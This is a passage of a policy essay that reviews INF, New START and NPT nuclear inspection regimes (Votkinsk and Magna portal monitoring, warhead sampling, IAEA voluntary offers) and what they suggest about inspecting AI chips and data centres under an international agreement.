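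Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to run the treaty's inspections. Its official history, Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), cites early estimates of up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year. The agency had to send American inspectors to 130 Soviet and East European sites and escort Soviet inspectors around 31 sites in the United States and Western Europe. One of its three deputy directors, chosen by the director of the FBI, was responsible for counterintelligence, so protecting American secrets was part of the agency's work from the beginning.

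### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The August retreat had also dropped the demand for resident inspectors at factories. That demand returned because of a different missile, the SS-25, which had a longer range than the SS-20 and remained legal. In October 1987 Soviet negotiators said that the two missiles' first stages looked alike. Workers at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, had assembled both missiles and were still assembling SS-25s. In August Carlucci had already mentioned evidence that the two came from the same plant.

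Each missile left Votkinsk in a sealed canister inside a railcar, and the canisters and railcars for the two types were similar. Satellite images would have shown only a train, and even an inspector standing next to it could not have told which missile it carried. An inspector who visited a few times a year would also have missed most of the trains. The Soviet side therefore revived the American idea and proposed that the United States keep inspectors at the factory gate all year.

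The treaty allowed only one stage of the SS-25 to look like a stage of the SS-20, so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by the length of the second stage. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official history, gives this length as 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, a difference of 20 centimetres.

Up to 30 Americans lived at the site. They measured railcars large enough to hold a banned missile and used an X-ray system to find the length and diameter of the second stage without opening the canister. Eight times a year they could choose a canister and have it opened. They also patrolled the outside of the plant but could never go in. A nurse who worked there recalled that the team was confined to about 2.5 acres and had to ask permission 24 hours before leaving, often without success. The inspectors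 would have learned how many SS-25s the factory was shipping but little about how to build one.

The SS-25 bases had no inspectors. Instead, up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the sliding roofs of the garages and bring out the missiles for satellites to photograph. Both methods let the United States check a narrow question about a banned missile while revealing little about a legal one.

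The X-ray system caused a serious dispute. It was ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials raised concerns about its safety, data storage and operating procedures, and in early March they refused to let it scan a missile railcar. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans watched the railcar for over a week before the Soviets took it away, and two more railcars left without a scan. Inspectors did look inside the first canister. Secretary of State James Baker protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and the scanner was working by the end of the month. The dispute could have ended the arrangement if either government had wanted a way out.

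The Soviet Union stationed inspectors at the Hercules company's plant in Magna, Utah, for the sake of reciprocity. Hercules had made rocket motors for America's Pershing II missile there until June 1987 and was still making other motors. It was the only American defence plant where Soviet inspectors were ever stationed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Crews put up a double fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around 185 acres of the plant and built a single exit road for any vehicle that could carry a missile or its longest stage. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week, but inspectors could search only those big enough to carry a Pershing II first stage.

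Hercules trained its staff in security before the inspectors came. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first head of the On-Site Inspection Agency, praised the company's cooperation after "a difficult start". He promised that escorts would make sure the inspectors "do what they have to, but no more". The fence and the exit road probably protected commercial secrets more than the escorts did, because the inspectors never needed to see the production line.

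The United States was more hospitable outside the plant. It arranged a $1.6 million housing complex for the Soviet team, with a swimming pool and a tennis court, and the Soviets paid for it.

### Why both sides accepted

The treaty gave both sides equal inspection rights, but the United States benefited more because it could inspect about four times as many sites. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. For Moscow, reciprocity meant that Soviet inspectors could check American bases in Western Europe and a plant in Utah, and that no Soviet official had to defend a one-sided arrangement at home.

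The National Security Archive documents show Gorbachev also trying to reach a second agreement, to halve long-range nuclear weapons, before Reagan left office. In February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that only a major initiative would bring the administration into serious negotiations, and that it would also repair the damage to the Soviet Union's reputation in Europe when nuclear testing resumed. The Soviet military supported the treaty because American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets within minutes. But many officers resented giving up the new SS-23, which they did not consider within the treaty's range.

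The ban on producing and testing these missiles made inspection easier, because inspectors no longer had to track a legal stock. In *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, Thomas Halsted, a former spokesman for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that inspections mattered less than their supporters claimed. He reasoned that the Soviet Union had little reason to hide SS-20s, since it could aim legal SS-25s at every target the SS-20 had covered. He also thought inspections that found nothing could increase suspicion, because Washington might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence.

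Halsted's point about motive fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which less inspection is needed when the temptation to cheat is weaker. It also helps explain why the United States could refuse a rule allowing inspection anywhere and still sign the treaty. His warning about suspicion was less accurate, at least in the early years. Inspectors watched both sides destroy their declared missiles on schedule, and a technical fix resolved the dispute at Votkinsk.

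The last condition was the consent of countries outside the treaty. American missiles stood in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, and Soviet missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The five Western governments signed a separate agreement with the United States on 11 December 1987 and exchanged notes with the Soviet Union, in which it promised to respect their laws. The notes let Soviet inspectors onto allied territory without making the allies part of the negotiations. This addressed the allies' concern about sovereignty, and limiting inspections to listed sites addressed their concern about other bases.

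### How the treaty ended

The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, after 13 years. According to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*, Russian inspectors left Magna, while American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START I, the later treaty on long-range weapons. Each side then relied on national technical means to check compliance with the INF ban.

NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* recounts that by 2013 at the latest, the United States was accusing Russia of violating the treaty, and Russia made accusations in return. Inspections had ended, so neither could send an inspector to settle the matter. Even continued inspections would have covered only sites connected with the missiles of 1987, and a country developing a new missile could have used another factory. A right to visit unlisted suspect sites would have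 helped, but Washington gave that up in August 1987. Russia might still have refused such a visit, as states under suspicion often do.

The United States announced its withdrawal in October 2018, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Russia then said it would not deploy missiles of this class unless the United States did so first. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by that promise.

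### What carries over to AI

The INF Treaty is evidence about American consent, and only indirectly about Chinese consent, since China never joined. Under the treaty, the United States accepted a rival's inspectors at the gate of a private defence plant for 13 years. But the administration that negotiated it would not accept them everywhere, even though it distrusted Soviet promises and had spent years demanding strict inspection. The agencies that objected in 1987 would have at least as much to protect now, because an AI inspector looking for hidden chips would want to visit their computing centres.

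The method used at Votkinsk would suit chip factories best. Monitors at the exit could count AI chips as they left without learning how the factory made them, much as the Americans counted missiles. Data centres are harder to inspect this way. At Votkinsk, inspectors could tell a banned missile from a legal one with a single measurement taken from outside the canister. Given Scher and Thiergart's doubts about outside measurements, inspectors at a data centre would probably have to look at logs or code, which is more intrusive than monitoring a factory's exit.

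Most proposed AI agreements also resemble the March 1987 draft more than the signed treaty, because they would restrict only some activities and leave large numbers of chips and models in legal use. Inspectors would have to find illegal activity among legal activity, and Washington originally thought it needed access to suspect sites in that situation. A complete ban on large data centres would be easier to check, but it would be a far greater sacrifice for both countries than giving up one class of missile.

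Nitze's reassurance about hidden weapons applies poorly to AI. A hidden SS-20 needed flight tests, trained crews and a base. Developers can test a secretly trained model indoors, and its users need only enough chips to run it. A government that missed the training run would have few later chances to detect the model. The Soviet Union also had the SS-25 as a legal substitute for the SS-20, but a state that gave up its most capable models might have no legal substitute and would then be more tempted to cheat.

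INF inspections also put fewer valuable secrets at risk than AI inspections would. Most INF inspectors looked at weapons that both countries were about to destroy, whereas AI inspectors would examine systems that companies and armies still depended on. Washington also had unusual influence over Hercules, a military contractor whose missile work depended on government orders. It would have less influence over an AI company that sold mainly to private customers, and the company's managers would ask what they would get in return for letting Chinese inspectors monitor its gates.

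## START and New START: limited inspections and their end

The treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, START I (in force from 1994 to 2009) and New START (2011 to 2026), are a closer match for AI inspections than the INF Treaty, because both sides kept most of the forces that inspectors checked.

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague in April 2010, and the U.S. Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26. The treaty allowed each country up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

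### Checking a list by sampling it

Under New START, each government gave the other a database of its long-range forces every six months and sent notifications of changes in between. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) describes the database as a full account of the weapons' exact locations. The two governments exchanged more than 2,300 notifications in the treaty's first 15 months. Moving a bomber out of its home country for more than 24 hours required a notification. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifying number, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, so an inspector who found a missile could check whether the database placed it there.

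Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year to check the other's list. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons. The other eight, called Type Two, were at sites that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage and repair facilities.

A small number of visits could still deter cheating. Suppose, for example, that a state secretly puts extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, and inspectors count the warheads on ten randomly chosen missiles a year. The chance that they find an overloaded missile is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the state overloads only 5% of its missiles, the chance falls to about 40%, but the state also gains less from cheating. Edward Warner, who represented the defence secretary in the negotiations, told senators in 2010 that each side would be deterred by knowing the other could uncover discrepancies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection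 Regime is the Key to New Start*.

Sampling works only if the state cannot correct the evidence before the inspectors see it, so the treaty also had rules on timing.

### One inspection from notice to departure

To inspect an American missile base in Montana, Russia would give at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, without naming the base. The two sides had already exchanged lists of inspectors. The host could send home any inspector it had previously convicted or expelled, or who had broken the inspection rules.

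The team would name the base only after landing. The base would then have to stop moving missiles while the host took the team there. American officers would brief the inspectors on the weapons present, including the number of warheads on each deployed missile, and the inspectors would choose one missile to check.

The crew would open the silo and expose the front of the missile after covering the reentry vehicles, the cone-shaped shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* notes that each reentry vehicle had to have its own cover. The inspectors could therefore count the covered shapes without seeing what was underneath. If the Americans said one of the objects was a decoy or ballast, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. They would compare their count with the briefing and record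 any disagreement in a report.

Inspectors left with a reliable count of the warheads on one missile but learned little about their design. This method addressed the objection about military secrecy unusually well because the treaty limited the number of warheads, so inspectors needed only a count. AI has no established equivalent, although researchers are working on methods with the same purpose.

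The procedure still needed safeguards against tricks by the host. For similar counts under START I, the U.S. State Department's *Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol* gave inspectors the right to watch the top of the silo continuously, so that nobody could remove a reentry vehicle before the count. The covers also posed a difficulty, so for the SS-25, the missile that Americans monitored at Votkinsk, Russia agreed to extra measurements, visual checks and seals. According to the U.S. Defense Department treaty site, these would confirm that the host had fitted the cover the same way as in an earlier demonstration.

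Both sides used nearly all the inspections they were allowed. Each carried out its full quota of 18 in 2011. By October of the treaty's second year, the Americans had carried out 14 and the Russians 12, according to the official tally, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. The two sides carried out 328 inspections over the life of the treaty. Two full quotas for nine years would come to 324, so neither side can have left many unused before inspections stopped.

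### What the two countries gave up after START I

New START was less intrusive than its predecessor in most respects, but not in counting warheads.

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Nine types | Two types |
| Warheads counted on a missile | A fixed number for each type of missile | The number actually on that missile |
| Missile factories | American residents at Votkinsk | No residents; 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile leaves |
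| Data broadcast during flight tests (telemetry) | Exchanged for nearly all tests | Exchanged for up to five tests a year |

The new counting rule corrected a large error. The old rule had assumed that every missile of a given type carried the same number of warheads. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads in the last START I data exchange, in July 2009, although the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200.

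Critics thought Washington had given up too much. *New START*, a paper by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found that only two of START I's main verification provisions had survived relatively intact. One was the reliance on satellites and other national technical means.

The U.S. State Department (2010) defended the changes, describing the new system as simpler and cheaper and saying it drew on 15 years of START I inspections. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) adds that many of the older provisions reflected the suspicion of the late Cold War.

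Reciprocity probably mattered more at Votkinsk. START I required resident monitoring only at factories that assembled mobile missiles. The United States had no mobile missiles, so once INF inspections ended in 2001, Russia was hosting resident inspectors and sending none. Telemetry exchange was similarly unequal, because Russia was testing new long-range missiles and the United States was not. The United States also needed the data less, since New START had no limits that required telemetry to verify.

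Advance notice replaced only part of the resident inspectors' work. According to the official *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, it helped each side follow missiles with satellites. Without the inspectors' measurements at the gate, the United States had to rely more on later finding each missile at a base with the right number on it.

### How the inspections stopped

The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the longest extension it allowed, but inspections did not resume.

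In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia closed its sites to American inspectors. It argued that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its own inspectors from working on equal terms. In November, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it postponed a meeting of the commission that dealt with disputes under the treaty. The United States declared Russia in violation on 31 January 2023, and three weeks later President Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation.

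Putin's explanation fits Coe and Vaynman's account of why states refuse inspection. Ukrainian drones had attacked Russian bomber bases. Putin said the West had helped, and he called its request to inspect such places absurd. A government at war had no reason to risk letting inspectors in, even if they might have learned little beyond what satellites already showed. The United States responded during 2023 by withholding its own data and notifications and cancelling Russian inspectors' visas.

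Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them after the treaty expired if Washington did the same (CGTN, *China calls on U.S., Russia to uphold nuclear disarmament responsibilities*, 2025), but he did not offer to readmit inspectors. President Donald Trump turned the offer down, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, writes in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the administration had not tried to negotiate a successor.

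Six months later there was still no dialogue. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that Moscow saw no point in proposing anything new. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have started "yesterday" (Dave DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

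New START was in force for 15 years, and inspections took place during about nine of them. On the fourth degree of acceptance, continuing when relations sour, this record is better than Russia's suspension alone would suggest. Inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and after the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019. Russia ended them only when the United States was arming a country that Russia was fighting. A dispute over Taiwan could put an AI agreement under similar strain.

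On-site inspections were also the first part of the treaty to end. The exchange of data lasted until 2023 and the limits until 2026. The United States and Russia could tolerate the loss of inspections for a time because missile forces change slowly and silos are visible by satellite. The parties to an AI agreement could tolerate only a shorter gap, because a large cluster could take only hours to finish a training run that the MIRI draft prohibits. Inspections could also lapse unintentionally, as they did when the pandemic pause became permanent although neither government had meant it to. Instruments already installed in a data centre would depend less on visas and flights than visiting inspectors do, but the host could still disconnect them.

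### Why China refuses to join

Trump has wanted a three-way nuclear treaty since his first term. In 2020 his envoy, Marshall Billingslea, proposed limiting all American, Russian and Chinese warheads, including those in storage. The Japan Times (2020) noted that this would require very intrusive verification. China refused and has given two main reasons.

China's arsenal is much smaller than the American one, with about 600 warheads in 2025 compared with about 3,700 in the American stockpile. Fu Cong, then the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, said in 2020 that China would join if the United States came down to a similar level, as Kinling Lo reported in the South China Morning Post. Neither side likes the alternatives, which are for China to accept a permanently lower limit than its rivals or for those rivals to let it catch up.

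The other reason is that openness makes the weaker side more vulnerable to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker can destroy 95% of the launchers it can locate. A state with 700 launchers at known locations would have 35 left, while a state with 100 would have five, which missile defences might stop. The smaller force depends on secrecy to survive, and a database like New START's would reveal its launchers' locations to its rival.

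*Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025), by Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, traces this view to Chinese leaders' conclusion that the superpowers tested as much as they needed and then wrote treaties to stop everyone else. When China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, it had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States 1,050. China has therefore prioritized building its forces and keeping them secret over reassuring others. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, states the government's position that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions. It also calls on the countries with the largest arsenals to make verifiable cuts, so China does not object to verification of others.

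American officials reply that China has the world's fastest-growing nuclear arsenal and that openness served both superpowers during the Cold War. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that arms control in this century is impossible without China. By Wu's figures, the stockpile did grow quickly, from around 260 warheads in 2015 to more than double that ten years later. Secrecy no longer protects the 320 missile silos that commercial satellites have found in three fields, though it still protects mobile missiles and submarines. Wu thinks that China should now give more weight to reducing risk. But he doubts that Chinese strategists will agree until they believe their forces could survive a first strike, and he considers American plans for missile defence and more warheads unhelpful.

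China's position in late 2026 was hard to read. On 15 October its embassy in Washington said that talks with the United States were possible if the US created the right conditions and respected China's core interests, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026). The next day, Sputnik also reported, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called it unfair, unreasonable and impossible for China to join disarmament talks at this stage. She had used almost the same words a year earlier, in CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Nuclear Arms Talk* (2025).

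At Shenzhen, Xi did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) treats this omission as notable, but it is weak evidence of a change because it came a month after Mao's statement. Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese had offered to stop building if he gave up 2,000 weapons, and that this was hard for him to do. If his account is accurate, China was still asking for American cuts, and the United States was still unwilling to make them.

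### Which country would be weaker in AI

China would be weaker in AI as well, but by a smaller margin. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The United States also has more computing power, because its companies design most of the advanced chips and its government restricts their export to China. The gap is harder to measure than a gap in warheads, partly because nobody outside China knows how many chips smugglers have brought in.

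China's argument about the test ban would apply easily to AI. A limit on new training runs would take effect after American companies had trained the most capable models and learned how to do it. Chinese officials could again conclude that the leading country had finished its experiments and wanted to prohibit everyone else's.

Its argument about exposure would only partly apply to AI. A register of data centres would give a rival a list of targets, which matters under a draft treaty that allows military strikes as a last resort. But large data centres are already hard to hide. China would probably worry more that inspectors would find smuggled chips or learn which shortages were holding its companies back, and that Washington would use this to tighten export controls.

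The country that is ahead also has more to lose from inspections of AI than it did from inspections of missiles. A Chinese inspector who read an American laboratory's training code might learn how to close a gap of several months, whereas a Russian inspector who counted covered warheads in Montana could not learn anything that would improve a Russian missile. The leading country would therefore have its own reason to refuse, and the United States could end up making the same argument for secrecy that it has rejected when China made it.

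## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: inspection for others, voluntary offers by the nuclear powers

China refuses to join missile treaties, but like the United States, it admits some international nuclear inspectors. Both do so under arrangements linked to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The inspectors come from the IAEA and check civilian nuclear programmes under its safeguards, while arms-control treaties cover weapons. Most countries have to accept these inspections, but the United States and China volunteered for them, and each government decides which of its sites the inspectors may choose from.

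### What Article III requires

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet that definition. Every other member counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it could build a nuclear weapon. Article III requires these other members, but not the five nuclear-weapon states, to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities.

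By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Of these, 144 also had in force an additional protocol, a supplement based on a model text from 1997. The protocol requires a state to report more of its nuclear work and lets inspectors visit places beyond the declared sites, sometimes at two hours' notice.

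In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Panda describes the exchange that made this acceptable. States without the bomb promised never to acquire it and to let inspectors check. In return, Article IV promised them access to civilian nuclear technology, and in Article VI the weapon states agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty also offered security, since a government that gave up the bomb could expect inspectors to check that its neighbours had done the same.

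### The complaint from West Germany and Japan

In the 1960s West Germany and Japan were building civilian nuclear industries and hoped to sell reactors and fuel abroad. Their main competitors were in the weapon states, whose plants would have no inspectors. West German and Japanese officials feared that inspections would interrupt production and raise costs, and that foreign inspectors would take industrial secrets home. AI companies might raise the same commercial objection today, although in the 1960s it came from governments whose companies were catching up.

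On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson said that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer within days. According to DTIRP, a Pentagon programme that prepares American sites for treaty inspections, the two offers were instrumental in winning over the major industrial states. The negotiators also made the inspections less intrusive. The treaty's preamble supports using instruments to track nuclear material at "certain strategic points". West German researchers had promoted this idea partly because it would give inspectors less reason to walk around the rest of a plant.

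West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976. The American agreement with the IAEA took effect only in December 1980, so both countries had joined relying on an American promise to accept inspections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American civilian nuclear plants, still gives the original reason for the arrangement, which is to show other countries that safeguards will not put their plants at an economic disadvantage.

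The American offer was therefore a gesture of commercial fairness, and nobody expected it to reveal anything about American weapons. A similar offer for AI could assure a Japanese company that its American competitors faced the same inconvenience, but the Japanese government would learn little from it about the most dangerous American models.

### What the United States offered

The agreement covers all nuclear material in all American facilities except those associated with activities of direct national security significance. The American government decides which facilities to exclude. When a company applies for a licence to build a new plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission nominates the plant for the list of eligible facilities, and federal agencies check whether it has national security significance. If it has none, the State Department sends the updated list to Congress and, if Congress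 does not object, to the IAEA. The IAEA then selects which of the listed facilities to inspect. The government can later remove a facility from the list.

The inspectors also have a narrower task in the United States than in countries such as Japan, where they look for any sign that material has gone to weapons. In the United States they check only that nobody withdraws material from a selected facility while it is under safeguards, except as the agreement allows. The United States can go on making weapons from other material.

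One clause obliges the IAEA, when choosing facilities, to take account of an American requirement to avoid discriminating between similar commercial firms. AI companies would probably insist on something like it, because a laboratory with inspectors in its data centre would complain, as West Germany did, if its closest competitor had none.

The United States signed its additional protocol in 1998, and it took effect in 2009, according to *IAEA Safeguards at United States Commercial Nuclear Facilities and Locations*, a presentation by the commission's Hanks. The protocol adopts the whole model text but adds two protections. A national-security exemption keeps inspectors out wherever they would gain access to activities of direct national security significance, or to locations or information associated with them. The United States may also use managed access around such activities, which means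 American officials can let inspectors in but cover or remove what they do not want seen.

The word "associated" makes the exemption broad, because it could cover a civilian laboratory that merely held information from a weapons programme. American law also requires officials to obtain a warrant if a private owner refuses to admit the inspectors. The U.S. Code records Congress's view that the protocol is "completely voluntary" for a weapon state and that accepting it may encourage other countries to do the same.

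### What China offered

China denounced the NPT as discriminatory for years and joined only in 1992. Its safeguards agreement, which took effect in 1989, applies to nuclear material in civilian facilities that China designates. The American offer, by contrast, includes every facility except the sensitive ones.

China's additional protocol took effect in 2002, seven years before the American one, and was the first that any nuclear-weapon state brought into force. It is much narrower than the American protocol. China reports mainly on its nuclear trade and joint projects with states that have no nuclear weapons, which helps the IAEA spot undeclared nuclear work in those states. The protocol gives inspectors no general right to visit other places in China.

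| | States without nuclear weapons | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement | Compulsory | Voluntary, in force 1980 | Voluntary, in force 1989 |
| What it covers | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Facilities without direct national security significance | Civilian facilities that China designates |
| Additional protocol | Voluntary; most have one | In force 2009 | In force 2002 |
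| What the protocol adds | More reporting, and visits beyond declared sites | The same, with a national-security exemption and managed access | Mainly reports on dealings with states that have no nuclear weapons |

For 2024 the IAEA concluded that nuclear material under safeguards in China and the other four weapon states had stayed in peaceful use or had left safeguards only as the agreements allowed. This conclusion covers only the selected facilities, whereas for a country such as Japan the IAEA can draw a conclusion about the whole nuclear programme.

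China's choices show more about its attitude to inspection than its compliance does. It moved faster than the United States on the protocol, which mostly exposed other countries' programmes, but agreed to little that would expose its own. It takes a similar position on missiles, supporting verification of the countries with the largest arsenals while treating its own transparency as voluntary.

### How few sites the IAEA visits

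The United States has made more than 250 commercially licensed facilities eligible for routine inspection, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Department of Energy adds some of its own. The IAEA has selected only a few. By the mid-2010s it was routinely inspecting only one American site, a plutonium store at Savannah River in South Carolina, and three in China: a power reactor, a research reactor and a uranium enrichment plant.

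Cost is one reason for such small numbers. When nearly 50 governments negotiated the standard safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971, financing was among the hardest questions. The American and British offers made it harder, because inspecting every eligible plant in both countries would have used up money that the IAEA needed for inspecting countries that might secretly build a bomb.

The other reason is that an inspection in a weapon state proves very little. Everyone knows the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so confirming that one reactor's fuel stayed where it should would not change anyone's estimate of their arsenals. The IAEA therefore picks sites for other purposes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the IAEA usually chooses facilities involved in international trade, or ones where it can improve its own methods. At the Chinese enrichment plant, for instance, inspectors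 could work with Russian-designed centrifuges.

The voluntary offers are weak evidence that either government would accept more intrusive inspections. Both governments signed and ratified their agreements and let inspectors into the facilities they asked to see, but the inspectors could choose only from a list that the host government had written. Both have also kept the arrangements going through bad relations with each other, which was easy because the inspections exposed so little.

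### Where the scale stops

The IAEA inspects some states without nuclear weapons more closely than others. Its analysts identify each route by which a state could obtain enough material for a bomb, such as diverting it from a declared plant or building a secret one, and estimate how long each would take. They sort the routes into those of two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. Inspectors check the shorter routes and the more sensitive materials more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states.

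Suppose two countries have equally good records. One has a single research reactor and would need six years to produce material for a bomb. The other enriches uranium for its power stations and could produce it in one year. The second country gets more inspections, even if nobody suspects it of anything. MIRI's draft puts the most inspectors where there are the most AI chips for the same reason.

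The nuclear system does not apply this reasoning to the weapon states. They need no time to obtain material for a bomb because they already have it, yet they receive some of the lightest inspection of any countries with large nuclear industries. The IAEA plans to consider later whether the new method can apply to voluntary offers, but a better method would not oblige the weapon states to open more sites.

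Under most proposals for inspecting AI, countries would be inspected in proportion to their computing capacity, including those with the most. The United States and China had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power by 2024, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), so inspections would fall mainly on two governments that are used to receiving the fewest nuclear inspectors for their size.

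### The case for expecting the same exemption

Both governments could model their position on the nuclear precedent. They could offer to list some commercial data centres, exclude any with national-security significance, and let an international agency choose a few to visit. They could also propose a cut-off date, like the treaty's 1967 date, so that any state that had trained a sufficiently capable model by then would count as an AI power with lighter duties. Officials in both capitals already know how such an arrangement works, and it has placed little burden on either country.

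American sceptics would add that heavy inspection is based on a misunderstanding of AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, and that arms control methods, which count and cap weapons, do not suit it. It also argues that China is behind in models and hardware and gains if everyone else slows down. A government that accepted this argument would see inspections in proportion to capacity as a Chinese attempt to restrict the leading country.

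How reasonable the exemption would be depends on the agreement's purpose. The NPT was mainly meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and inspectors can check whether Brazil is building a bomb without visiting American weapons plants. An AI agreement with a similar aim, such as keeping the most dangerous models out of the hands of other states and terrorist groups, could exempt the United States and China from most inspections without defeating its purpose. Both might like that agreement, since it would protect their lead.

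### Why an exemption would defeat some agreements

Exemptions would work differently in an agreement to limit the most powerful AI models, because the exempted countries would be the ones building them. By the *Bulletin*'s figure, an agency that left out the United States and China would cover less than a third of the world's computing power. MIRI's drafters reject any agreement that leaves out both countries.

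A national-security exemption would also exclude far more from inspection in AI than it does in the nuclear industry. More than 250 American nuclear facilities are still eligible for inspection because power reactors are separate from weapons plants. The *Bulletin* notes that AI has no such division between civilian and military. If an army uses a company's model, the data centre that trained it is arguably "associated" with national security. With the same wording as its nuclear protocol, the American government could exclude every leading data centre. China would not need an exemption, because it could leave its own data centres off its list.

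Other states would probably resent the exemption, as they have in the nuclear case. Their main complaint there is that the weapon states have not kept their Article VI promise. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the treaty's 2026 review conference ended without agreement on a final document, as the two before it had. China is building up its forces, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal. A country with few AI chips could reasonably doubt a promise by Washington and Beijing to restrain themselves later.

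But resentment has done less damage to the NPT than one might expect from this record. North Korea is the only member that has announced its withdrawal, and nearly every other country still accepts safeguards. The weapon states have tolerated the complaints for more than half a century. The United States and China could expect to do the same with AI, so neither is likely to give up an exemption because it is unfair. The argument about where the danger lies is stronger, because it appeals to their own safety.

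Other states' bargaining power may matter more than their anger. Johnson made his offer because West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb, and a treaty without them would have been worth much less. Few countries today could train a leading AI model on their own, but the United States and China both depend on foreign suppliers, chiefly in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, for advanced chips and the machines that make them. Those governments could make inspections of American and Chinese data centres a condition of their cooperation. The precedent suggests they would get an offer covering commercial sites, because that was enough in 1967.

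The NPT exempts Washington and Moscow from compulsory safeguards, but they accepted much heavier inspections from each other under the INF and START treaties. The same division could work for AI, with the United States and China voluntarily offering light inspections to the rest of the world and inspecting each other strictly. The United States has experience of both kinds of inspection, but China has accepted only the light, voluntary kind and has refused reciprocal inspections whenever the United States has proposed them for nuclear forces.

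### Whether the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

The nuclear comparison is popular. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 academic works that draw lessons for AI from it. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA. The heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, have also looked to the IAEA as a model, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

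Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, another specialist on nuclear policy, criticised the comparison in a 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. They point out that nobody releases nuclear weapons to the public, whereas AI companies regularly release "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability" (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Once a company has published a model's weights, inspectors at the data centre where it was trained cannot control where the copies go. The objection is weaker for models that stay on their developers' own computers.

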